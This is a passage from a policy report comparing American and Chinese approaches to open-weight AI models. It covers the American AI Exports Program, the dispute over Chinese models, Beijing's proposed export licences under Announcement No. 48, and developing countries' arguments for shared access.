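Other Americans who want their country to win give nearly the opposite advice. They expect the winner to be the country whose technology everyone else builds on, so they see the firm in Jakarta as a customer to win over. The Trump administration holds both this view and the restrictive one. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced its new chip licences (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The same day, it named the first 33 packages of American AI that it will promote to foreign buyers.

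### From a free download to a paying customer

The argument has three steps. First, the Jakarta firm downloads an American open-weight model because it is free and good enough to draft contracts. Second, its engineers fine-tune the model on Indonesian contracts, write software around it and learn where it goes wrong. They share some of their tools, which makes the model easier for the next Indonesian firm to adopt. Third, as the product grows, the firm needs more computing power and buys it from the country whose chips and cloud services run the model best.

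OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) described the second step as a "network effect". When many developers use the same model, each fine-tuned version or speed improvement helps all of them, as happened with Linux, the free operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers. OpenAI also called AI models a form of "soft power" and hoped that good open ones would persuade "swing states" to build on "democratic AI and not autocratic AI".

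The first step is easy to believe, but the second is weaker for models than it was for operating systems. The same free software can run American and Chinese open models behind the same interface. To switch, the Jakarta firm would have to repeat its fine-tuning and tests, which might take weeks, but it would already have the contracts it needs for that work. Lindy's move to DeepSeek suggests that customers can leave for a better price.

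The third step depends little on where the model comes from. Alibaba's Qwen runs well on Nvidia chips, and American cloud companies can host it, so a Kenyan firm that picks a Chinese model may still pay an American company to run it. Changing chips is harder than changing models, because developers have written much of their AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. The American platform is therefore more secure in chips than in models, which gives Washington a reason to sell the two together.

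### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI, which argues that such models help start-ups avoid depending on a closed provider and suit businesses and governments whose data is too sensitive to send to such a provider. FedScoop quotes the plan's claim that open models "could become global standards in some areas of business" and in academic research, and so have "geostrategic value".

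The plan lets each developer decide whether to publish its weights. The government would make open development easier, for example by improving start-ups' and academics' access to computing power and encouraging small businesses to adopt open models. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) describes this support as unexpected because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge.

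A separate passage proposes exporting the whole American "stack", from chips to applications and standards, to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The White House warns that these countries will turn to America's rivals if the United States does not meet their demand. In the earlier worked example's terms, the administration thinks *p* is high.

The two passages offer foreigners different things. Anyone can download an open model without joining an alliance, while an export package goes to a buyer Washington is willing to supply. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the export programme on the day the plan came out. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, calls the programme a largely overlooked part of the plan.

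### The supply of American open models

OpenAI published its two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two weeks after the plan. Their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell them. The larger model has 117 billion weights, most of them stored at about four bits each, so it takes up roughly 60 gigabytes and fits on one H100 chip, whereas Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight. The smaller model runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The larger model cuts the Nairobi firm's chip costs from about $200,000 to $25,000, and the smaller one cuts them to almost nothing if its Swahili is good enough.

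Nvidia also gives away a family of models called Nemotron and publishes much of their training data and code. That makes them closer to open-source AI than most open-weight releases are. Nvidia has an unusually good commercial reason to give models away, because people need chips to run them and Nvidia sells the chips. But it benefits from Chinese open models for the same reason, so its interests only partly match the US government's.

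Meta used to be the main American supplier of open-weight models. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and in April 2026 the company launched a new flagship model, Muse Spark, without releasing its weights.

Meta's change of course shows a weakness in the argument. Even if free American models help the United States as a whole, the company that trains them pays for them, and much of the income goes to firms that sell chips and cloud services. The government could make up some of the difference. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, for open models aimed at scientists. This helps research, but a single leading model can cost more than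 that.

### How the American AI Exports Program works

The export programme relies on companies' desire to sell their products. A consortium of companies assembles a "full-stack" package, covering every layer from chips to finished applications. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) excludes companies from "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China, and companies controlled by those countries or their nationals.

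| Layer | Contents | Main rule on suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, networks and cloud services | American content should normally make up at least 51% of the value |
| Data | Systems for preparing and labelling data | No suppliers from countries of concern |
| Models | AI models and systems | The model's owner must normally be at least 51% American-owned; the rule is looser for open-weight models |
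| Security | Protection for the models and systems | No suppliers from countries of concern |
| Applications | Tools for health, farming, law, government and other uses | No suppliers from countries of concern |

An American company has to lead each consortium, but foreign companies can join. The Nairobi firm could supply its medical tool for the applications layer, or help install a package in Kenya. If it had built the tool by fine-tuning Qwen, it would probably have to rebuild it first, because the department will not approve a package that contains a Chinese open-weight model.

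Other foreign open-weight models are allowed if a majority-American company deploys, adapts and supports them. A consortium could therefore offer Brazil an open model from Mistral, but normally not a closed one. In exceptional cases a foreign "national champion" may supply the main hardware or the model, but only for a package that its own country will buy. So an Indonesian company could in principle provide the model for an Indonesian package, but could not use the programme to sell that model to Malaysia.

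The department puts approved packages on a "menu" that American officials show to foreign governments and companies. Sellers may also get introductions, faster review of export licences and referrals to federal lenders. Buyers could then get quicker delivery and cheaper finance, but approval guarantees neither a licence nor a loan. That matters to local companies in Jakarta because the November chip rule covers them.

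### What the programme has produced so far

Companies had submitted 78 applications to the US AI export program when its first round closed on 30 June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce Department official, said this was three times what the department had expected. "This is a race America has to win," he said, according to the news agency IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

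The department aimed to decide within about 80 days of receiving an application, but it did not name the first 33 consortia until mid-November. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI ("super intelligence") Exports Program. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, lead the 33 consortia, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026).

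One of the 33 packages comes from Salesforce, a business software company. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a bundle of Salesforce's cloud system, its data-management tools, and AI agents that run on Salesforce's own models or other companies'. This would suit a ministry that wants a finished service, but a developer who wants to examine a model and build on it would probably do better to download gpt-oss.

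Applicants in the first round did not have to name a buyer, so a place on the menu does not mean that a sale has been made. A second track, for groups that form around a particular deal, opened for applications on 30 November. These groups need to cover only the layers that the deal requires. There have been few actual projects so far. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) identifies the first as a data centre in South Korea, a close American ally that was unlikely to build its AI on Chinese technology.

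The largest recent deal was between governments, and the announcement does not mention the programme. On 23 November the United States agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar by the end of 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). American companies will operate the data centres that receive up to 200,000 of them. Qatar's national AI company can have the other 100,000. That is about twice the number of H100s that the abandoned Diffusion rule would have allowed a country in its middle group over three years. Qatar also accepted security checks on who uses the chips, on site and remotely.

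It is too early to tell whether the programme will win customers who would otherwise have gone to China. The Qatar deal shows that Washington will send many chips to a rich partner on agreed terms, but it offers little evidence of what a software firm in Nairobi can expect.

### The dispute over Chinese open models

If the winner is the country whose models others build on, then American companies' use of Chinese models is embarrassing for the US government. The success of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 made the problem urgent in July 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios, lists regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and security warnings as options that officials were considering. In 2025 the Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List.

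The Entity List mainly restricts what people may send to a listed company. The article's claim that listing a laboratory would effectively block Americans from using its technology without a licence is therefore doubtful for weights that anyone can download. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025, but Nvidia still compressed its GLM-5.2 model and Hugging Face still used it in July 2026.

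Four days after the Axios report, about 270 companies and other organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts on its website. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed it, as did foreign companies such as Mistral, Cohere, SAP and Siemens, but Anthropic did not.

The signatories argue that American leadership depends on AI spreading through factories, hospitals, farms and small businesses, rather than on a single frontier model. They say open weights help because customers can choose a cheaper model for a routine job, keep their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They ask the government to widen access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

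Supporters concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers can find faults that a closed company might miss. The Hugging Face break-in supports the point about defenders, although the model that helped was Chinese. The argument is weaker for dangers that defenders cannot quickly repair. A hospital can patch its software in a week, but protecting a population against a new disease takes longer.

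The letter also defends distillation as a normal way to improve models and asks for narrow legal remedies against people who unlawfully copy closed ones. It does not mention China, which may have helped to collect signatures, since signatories could support open weights without saying whether they meant Chinese ones. Coinbase, for example, signed it and uses Chinese models. Many other signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that becomes more valuable when models are cheap. Google, OpenAI and Meta all keep their best models closed, so signing commits them to very little.

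### What the government has done instead of a ban

The existing limits mostly concern public money. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and bars contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. Several states forbid it on government devices. The export programme similarly excludes Chinese open-weight models, so a consortium that wants federal help has to leave them out.

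Private companies remain free to use Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October 2026, Washington had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. Congress has advanced a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

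In November officials were discussing a rule that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The rule would cover Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report carried by ChinaTechNews.com, says it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. The idea appeals to officials because it might discourage companies from using Chinese models without provoking Beijing or American industry as much as a ban would.

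### Could the government enforce a ban?

Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. A ban on using Chinese models would work best against large American companies. Airbnb, for example, has lawyers and auditors and would probably comply at once. The government could also order Hugging Face, another American company, to delete the model files, and could tell American cloud companies to stop offering the models.

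Small companies would be much harder to police. A start-up could fine-tune Qwen, rename it and run it on its own server without sending anything to Alibaba. Specialists can sometimes recognise a model's origin from its weights or answers, but somebody would first have to suspect the start-up and get access to its model. Qwen's files would also remain on sites outside American control, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

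American law would not normally stop the Jakarta firm from using Qwen in Indonesia, but a ban could still affect it. The firm might lose its usual download site and its American cloud host. An American law firm buying the contract tool might also insist on a different model, even if other customers were happy with Qwen.

The government could more easily stop American developers from publishing weights, because only a few companies can train strong models and officials know who they are. But a ban would raise a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. A ban would also push foreign developers towards Chinese weights, which is close to the worst result for people who want the world to build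 on American technology.

### What foreign buyers want

Foreign governments may want American technology without wanting to depend on America. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (April 2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the export programme's success may depend on whether it can meet demand for AI sovereignty. Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri, who wrote the paper, admit that the term is ill-defined. But many countries would rather define it themselves than accept Washington's definition, according to the Boston Global Forum's summary of the paper, *CNAS Insight* (2026).

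Suppose AI sovereignty means the ability to choose, run and govern the AI a country depends on. The export programme lets a buyer choose among American-led packages, but these exclude Chinese parts from most layers. Applicants must explain who will own and operate the system, but the eligibility rules do not require the owner or operator to be the buyer. A package built on a closed model could stop working as suddenly as Fable 5 did. The rules allow packages that run open weights on the buyer's own machines, but do not favour them.

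Some supporters of exports would rather persuade countries not to pursue AI sovereignty. ITIF's *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025), also from a Washington think tank, urged the department to promote "an alternative to AI sovereignty rooted in openness and competition". This position has some merit, because a small country can waste a lot of money on a national model that nobody uses. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* likewise warns against selling chips for sovereignty projects that are unlikely to succeed.

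But ITIF was writing six months before the order on Fable 5, and that order made it harder to recommend relying on American suppliers. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, who called the order "another wake-up call" for Europe. Its author was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance damaged foreign trust in American internet companies, and he saw a similar reaction building.

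The way American officials promote the models may not help either. The Institute for Progress' *America's AI Exports Program* advises officials to drop the word "dominance" abroad and talk about the buyer's problems. It also suggests giving buyers tools to test American models themselves, which would be more persuasive than a change of vocabulary.

Winter-Levy and Tawil find that the programme achieves most in countries where China is a credible alternative, but those are the countries that most want to keep both suppliers. They suggest that in some cases a foreign government should first describe what it needs, then choose among competing American companies. This competition would reduce the risk of dependence on one company, but it would not help if Washington cut off access.

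### Access offered in order to win

American officials now talk about sharing AI as well as winning. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, described the export programme as "sharing a trusted, sovereign AI stack with the world" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026). He also said there that he hoped to make America the "indispensable engine" of its partners' AI. These aims are in tension, because a country cannot easily have sovereignty over AI that depends on another country.

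Once a developer has downloaded a model, the motive for releasing it hardly matters. The Nairobi firm's copy of gpt-oss works equally well whether OpenAI released it to help Kenyan patients or to keep Kenya from using Qwen, and the licence lets the firm keep it. In this respect, competition between the United States and China has done a good deal for people in other countries.

The motive matters more in deciding who gets help next. Under the export programme's rules, a proposal generally has a stronger case if American support could sway a buyer who is choosing between American technology and a rival's. A supporter of shared access would instead give priority to the places with the least access, including poor countries that Washington would rank low because no Chinese company is seeking their business.

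It also affects whether the releases continue. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, *p* in the worked example would fall, and an American government that cared only about its lead would have less reason to want open models. Developers in Nairobi and Jakarta who rely on American open weights therefore have a stake in Chinese companies continuing to publish theirs, even if they never download a Chinese model.

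## China's case for open source, and the limits it is setting

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and their government encourages this. The government describes open source as a way to share AI with poorer countries. In October 2026, however, it proposed requiring companies to get an export licence before publishing their largest models, and promised to grant those licences almost automatically. Developers in Nairobi and Jakarta who want future Chinese models now depend partly on how well Beijing keeps that promise.

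### Beijing's argument

Chinese leaders argue that AI will drive economic growth, that a few rich companies could keep it to themselves, and that open models help to prevent this. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned of an emerging AI "monopoly". Many of the delegates came from developing countries, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Li invited them to join a new international body in which every country would have a seat, whatever its wealth.

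China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same conference. The plan supports cross-border open-source communities and calls for help with computing infrastructure and skills in developing countries. That help matters because a free model is little use to a ministry without computers to run it and engineers to adapt it. The plan sets out aims but does not bind any country to act on them.

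Xi Jinping made the case again when he opened the next conference on 17 July 2026. "We must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing," he said, as translated in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). Webster thinks some observers read too much into this line when they took it as a decision to keep releasing models whatever the risk. Openness was the first of four views Xi offered, but the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and he ended by asking for better measures against loss of control.

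The phrase "open source and openness" dates from the 2017 plan in which China set itself the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Nobody had built a large language model then, and the phrase referred to sharing technology in general. Chinese policy has therefore treated AI as both a race and a technology to share from the beginning.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster CCTV, adds a safety argument. Its post of 22 October 2026, *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, points out that training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips but testing one takes far fewer, so many more institutions can look for dangers once the weights are public. This is true, but finding a danger in a published model does not remove it from the copies people already have.

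### The World AI Cooperation Organization

A year after Li's proposal, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will be headquartered there. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the organization as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony.

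The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan also signed, according to CADE's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Tanzania, Georgia and Iran, followed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). That makes at least 36 countries. Some are on bad terms with Washington, but others, such as Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam, do plenty of business with both the United States and China.

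The benefits to members are less clear. Li's original offer covered training, research partnerships and shared open-source models. The July 2026 conference also produced an AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). The most specific benefit so far is in the October export proposals, in which the Commerce Ministry promised to make it easier to export technology that members need for training, sharing technology with each other and writing rules together. The ministry did not explain how, or by how much.

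Membership makes no difference to a firm that wants to download Qwen, because anyone can. It could matter to the Indonesian government if it wanted Chinese engineers to train its staff, or wanted to run an unpublished Chinese model on its own servers. The organisation's value to members therefore depends largely on what Chinese companies do not already give away to everyone.

Chinese commentary presents the organisation as an alternative to American export controls. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) summarises the choice as one between an open and inclusive path led by China and a restrictive one led by the United States. This argument has some force for at least two founders, Indonesia and Brazil, because Washington's November chip rule names both. The rule names them because of the risk of resale, not their membership of a Chinese organisation,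 but officials in Jakarta can reasonably notice that Beijing is offering easier terms while Washington imposes harder ones.

### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Private companies have their own reasons, separate from the government's wish to share AI, for giving away models that were expensive to build. One is publicity. Webster argues that DeepSeek's sudden fame in January 2025 showed other Chinese start-ups how an open release could attract investors and staff. Many developers also want users. BOFIT (2026), a Bank of Finland institute that follows the Chinese economy, says that American chip controls and tight financing pushed Chinese companies to concentrate on efficient models and large user bases.

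The shortage of chips also means that a developer loses less income by giving a model away. A company with too few chips has to divide them between training its next model and answering customers' requests, so it cannot serve every customer itself. If it publishes the weights, other companies can buy chips and answer many of the requests.

Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Huawei's engineers can start making a model run well on their hardware as soon as they download it, without the developer's cooperation that a closed model would require. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* quotes a Chinese writer who says that domestic chips are "rapidly dismantling" the advantage Nvidia gets from its CUDA software. The article argues that Washington can control chip exports but not the software that people write for Chinese chips.

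"Rapidly" seems optimistic, since the same article notes that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's and that factories cannot make enough of them. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) gives a similar account from people in the industry. They put Huawei's chips about two generations behind, and said that Chinese companies still train their best models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class hardware, which they reach through partners abroad. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access is aimed at those arrangements.

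The Chinese state has reasons to welcome open releases. Webster suggests that people who build on Chinese technology may think better of China and buy more from its cloud companies, and that cheap open models undercut American developers' high prices. The American case for exporting open models is much the same, with the countries reversed.

Most of these motives could weaken. A company with plenty of money and chips needs less free publicity and can serve its own customers. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October 2026, so it may not stay short of money. A country also gives up less by publishing while it is behind. In the worked example from the first section, the rival gained 5 from studying a released model. American companies probably gain much less than that from a Chinese model, because they usually have better ones. If Chinese developers caught up, American companies would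 gain more, and a government concerned with its lead would have more reason to keep the weights in the country.

### Announcement No. 48

China has long kept a catalogue of technologies whose export it controls. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the 2025 version and explains that it has two parts. One lists technologies that companies may not export under any circumstances. The other is much longer and lists technologies they may export subject to restrictions, which in practice means with a licence.

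On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48 (Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The first of its three clauses proposes 40 additions to the catalogue, the second invites comments, and the third requires companies to register certain exports immediately.

The new controls in Clause 1 would cover 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biotechnology. The ministries would ban 14 of them and restrict the other 26. The table gives the main proposals for AI models and agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves), as Yuyuan Tantian and the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson described them.

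| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Large models above a threshold of computing, size or capability | Restricted |
| Large models trained on "important data", whatever their size | Restricted |
| Large models trained on "core data", whatever their size | Banned |
| Agents above a set level of performance | Restricted |
| Agents built specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Banned |
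| AI that helps to find software flaws | Restricted |
| AI that generates and alters malicious code | Banned |

"Core data" is China's most sensitive legal category of data, followed by "important data". A model small enough to run on a laptop would fall under the ban if its developer had trained it on core data. The additions also cover hardware, including the design of AI chips and the fast links that connect chips in large clusters.

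The thresholds for large models are more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters (weights), or capability in the global top ten. Yuyuan Tantian lists these without explicitly saying that any one is enough. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) treats size alone as sufficient, and *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) joins the three with "or".

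A model can exceed the computing threshold or the size limit without exceeding the other. Developers often estimate training computation as six times the number of weights used for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. Many large models use only a small fraction of their weights for each token. For example, training a model that has 2.8 trillion weights but uses 50 billion at a time would take about 9 × 10^24 operations on 30 trillion tokens. That is less than a tenth of the computing threshold, although the model is well over the size limit. A model that uses all of its 400 billion weights would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train on 50 trillion tokens, which passes the computing threshold at a fifth of the size limit.

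The top-ten test compares a model with its competitors, so a model controlled in March could be exempt by September because better ones had appeared. This spares the ministries from rewriting the rule every year, but rankings of AI models differ, and the official explanation does not specify which one to use. The test also covers the models that foreign developers most want.

The clause excludes technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. The Commerce Ministry gave further exceptions the same day in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Foreigners' use of a restricted model through an API, a website, an app or online software does not count as an export, nor does supplying a lightweight version for use on a device. The ministry's main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, so installing a restricted model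 on servers abroad does count as an export.

The ministry promises automatic licences for several kinds of export, including publishing AI technology as open source, running a company's own computing centres abroad, having chips made abroad, joint research and work on international standards. It sums up the procedure in four characters that mean roughly "report it and it goes". No licence exists for a banned technology, so a developer could not use the automatic route to publish a model trained on core data.

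Under clause 2, the public had from 16 October to 15 November to comment on the list, the thresholds and the exceptions. By early December the ministries did not appear to have issued a final catalogue, so the thresholds are still proposals and no company needs a licence because of them yet.

The registration duty in Clause 3 took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The Commerce Ministry can add other cases by notice. The company names the recipient and the country, describes the technology and its purpose, and estimates the price. It must also judge for itself whether its technology is on the list, and register exports it has begun but not finished.

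The rule about foreign ownership is aimed at foreign acquisitions and has little to do with open weights. Regulators had been asking companies how to stop Western buyers from acquiring China's best start-ups. In April, Caixin reported that China's planning agency had ordered Meta to undo its purchase of the AI company Manus.

### How the proposals differ from American controls

The Commerce Ministry says the proposals target no particular country. Yuyuan Tantian argues that China regulates kinds of technology, whereas the Biden administration's Diffusion rule sorted countries into groups. That is mostly accurate, since the Chinese draft has no national quotas and a firm in Nairobi would face the same thresholds as one in Paris. But members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get easier terms than other countries.

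For outside developers, a more important difference is which kind of access each government leaves unrestricted. In June 2026 Washington stopped foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on the company's servers, but it did not restrict published weights. Beijing proposes to leave use through Chinese servers free of export controls and to require a licence before the weights of a restricted model leave the country. Beijing's approach makes sense for a government, because it can later cut off a service but cannot recall weights that have left the country. For the same reason, a customer who fears being cut off would prefer to have the weights.

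Yuyuan Tantian openly wants more than security. The account hopes that other countries will come to recognise China's rules through international bodies, and that this will give China a larger say in the global contest over technology. As it presents the policy, shared access is partly a means to national advantage.

### Kimi K3 and a successor of the same size

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights. It was the world's largest open-source model, according to Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026), though by the definitions used here it is an open-weight model. K3 exceeds the proposed size limit by 40%, but the new controls would not cover it because it is already public. A Kenyan company could continue to download K3, fine-tune it and sell products based on it.

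Suppose Moonshot trains a successor with the same number of weights, uses no sensitive data, and finishes after the catalogue comes into force. The successor's treatment depends on how it reaches foreign users.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the proposals |
|---|---|
| K3's existing public weights | No control |
| The successor, through Moonshot's API, website or app | No licence |
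| The successor, as published open weights | Licence, which the ministry promises to grant automatically |
| The successor, on Moonshot's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| The successor, unpublished, on an Indonesian customer's servers | Licence after ordinary review, with easier terms possible for a member country |

As the last row shows, Moonshot could probably publish the weights for the whole world more easily than it could supply them privately to one bank in Jakarta. The American Diffusion rule created the same oddity. It follows from wanting to encourage open source while controlling private transfers, but it means that how closely officials examine a model does not depend on the risk of it spreading.

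Moonshot could also avoid the size test by making the successor smaller, with, say, 1.9 trillion weights. It would then need a licence only if the model met the computing test, the top-ten test or one of the other conditions. Many outside developers would welcome a smaller model. At one byte per weight, K3 takes up 2,800 gigabytes and needs at least 35 H100 chips, which would cost $875,000 at $25,000 each. The Nairobi firm would have to pay somebody else to run K3.

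An improved version of K3 might need a licence, because the exclusion covers only technology that is already public, and new weights would not be public until Moonshot released them. Users could keep using the July version but might have to wait for a corrected one.

### The DeepSeek and MiniMax registrations

The only cases reported so far come from Yuyuan Tantian's post of 22 October, which says that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had completed registration since the announcement, then released models openly and licensed them for use abroad. If so, registration took at most six days, too short a delay to be a real obstacle.

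English-language reports overstated this. One headline described the companies as "cleared" to take their models abroad, and *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls the result an approval, though it also notes that foreigners were already using DeepSeek. The Chinese text describes companies completing a registration. Under clause 3, a company tells the ministry what it is exporting, whereas under the final rules it would ask for permission, which the ministry could in principle refuse.

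The cases are also weak evidence. Neither company had commented when Reuters asked. The post does not name the models, so nobody can check whether they would have crossed any of the thresholds. The account also has ties to the state broadcaster, and it had much more reason to publicise two smooth registrations than a delay during a week when people were asking whether China was becoming less open.

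Still, the registrations suggest that Beijing treats a worldwide open release as an export that a company should report, although this is not explicit in the announcement. They also suggest that officials did not use the interim period to hold releases back. Better evidence would be the application, licence and release dates for a model known to be above a threshold. Several consecutive cases, from small companies as well as famous ones, would justify calling the process automatic.

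### Is China closing its models?

In early July 2026 it looked as though Beijing might limit foreigners' downloads of model weights. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that the Commerce Ministry had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about such limits. Foreign customers would still have been able to use the models as a service. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) adds that officials were considering limits on funding for AI start-ups and might treat leaks of proprietary model technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

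The October proposals are much milder. Officials kept the distinction between using a service and downloading weights, but they chose automatic licences for open releases instead of limits on downloads. Industry seems to have influenced the proposals. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that several AI entries had changed since the first draft, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. They now want clearer instructions on how to comply.

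Chinese developers also give some reason to expect continued openness. In July, the heads of Chinese AI laboratories told Asia Society's researchers that the government was not pressing them to close their models. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who say that the new list will not impede technological exchange. Analysts quoted in a state newspaper would be very unlikely to say otherwise, so the laboratories' account is more useful. But the laboratories' leaders spoke while officials were still discussing restrictions, and Asia Society thinks that the agreement in favour of open weights may be less durable than the leaders believe.

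The powers Beijing is acquiring are more worrying than how it has used them. Once the catalogue is in force, the Commerce Ministry will have a legal definition of the models it cares about, and their developers will need a licence before publishing them. The ministry could then make licences harder to get by changing its policy, without having to build a new system. It also promises to adjust the catalogue as technology develops. It presents this as a way to remove outdated entries, but it could equally add new ones.

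Even without such a change, the bans could stop an open release, because a developer could not get a licence for a model that officials classified as technology for generating malicious code. The public descriptions do not make clear how officials would classify a general model that writes contracts and debugs software but can also write an effective computer virus.

Webster, writing in August, thinks Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead it to close models, because the authorities already watch Chinese internet users closely, developers build some political discipline into the weights, and running a top model takes expensive hardware. He thinks the threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests is a more plausible reason, but infers from the continued releases that officials did not yet consider the risk too high. Analysts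 disagree about how close the risk is to that level. RANE rates Z.ai's GLM-5.2 almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws, while British and American government testers found a larger gap for Kimi K3.

The two sides disagree more about what would happen under pressure than about the present. For now, the evidence favours continued openness, because developers are still publishing weights and the proposals make special provision for them. The best models of the next few years are less certain to be open, since they are above the thresholds and the most likely to alarm officials in Beijing. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) reached a similar view in July, before the proposals came out. It said Chinese open models were unlikely to disappear, but advised against assuming that every future model would be open.

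## The case for shared access made by developing countries and civil society

Developers in Nairobi and Jakarta can choose between American and Chinese open-weight models largely because the United States and China are each trying to stay ahead of the other. Many developing countries' governments and many campaign groups think access to AI should rest on something more dependable than that rivalry. They give four main reasons, often combining them in speeches, although each supports a somewhat different policy. They also have to explain who would pay for the models.

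### Who gains from AI

People in poorer countries already supply and label data for training AI, but most of the income goes elsewhere. In *AI and the Global South*, Danish (2026) warns that without new policies these countries could remain "a source of data and cheap labour". Danish works at the South Centre, a Geneva-based organisation of developing countries' governments, though the paper gives the author's own views. Danish puts global investment in AI at over $1.5 trillion and finds that it remains concentrated in a handful of large economies.

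This is an argument for a share of the proceeds, and free models are only one way to provide it. A Kenyan who labels images for an American company gains nothing from an open-weight model if she cannot run it. Danish cites figures from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, showing that 94% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with only 23% in low-income countries. The other 77% of people in low-income countries need a connection before any model, open or closed, is much use to them.

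### What a copy costs

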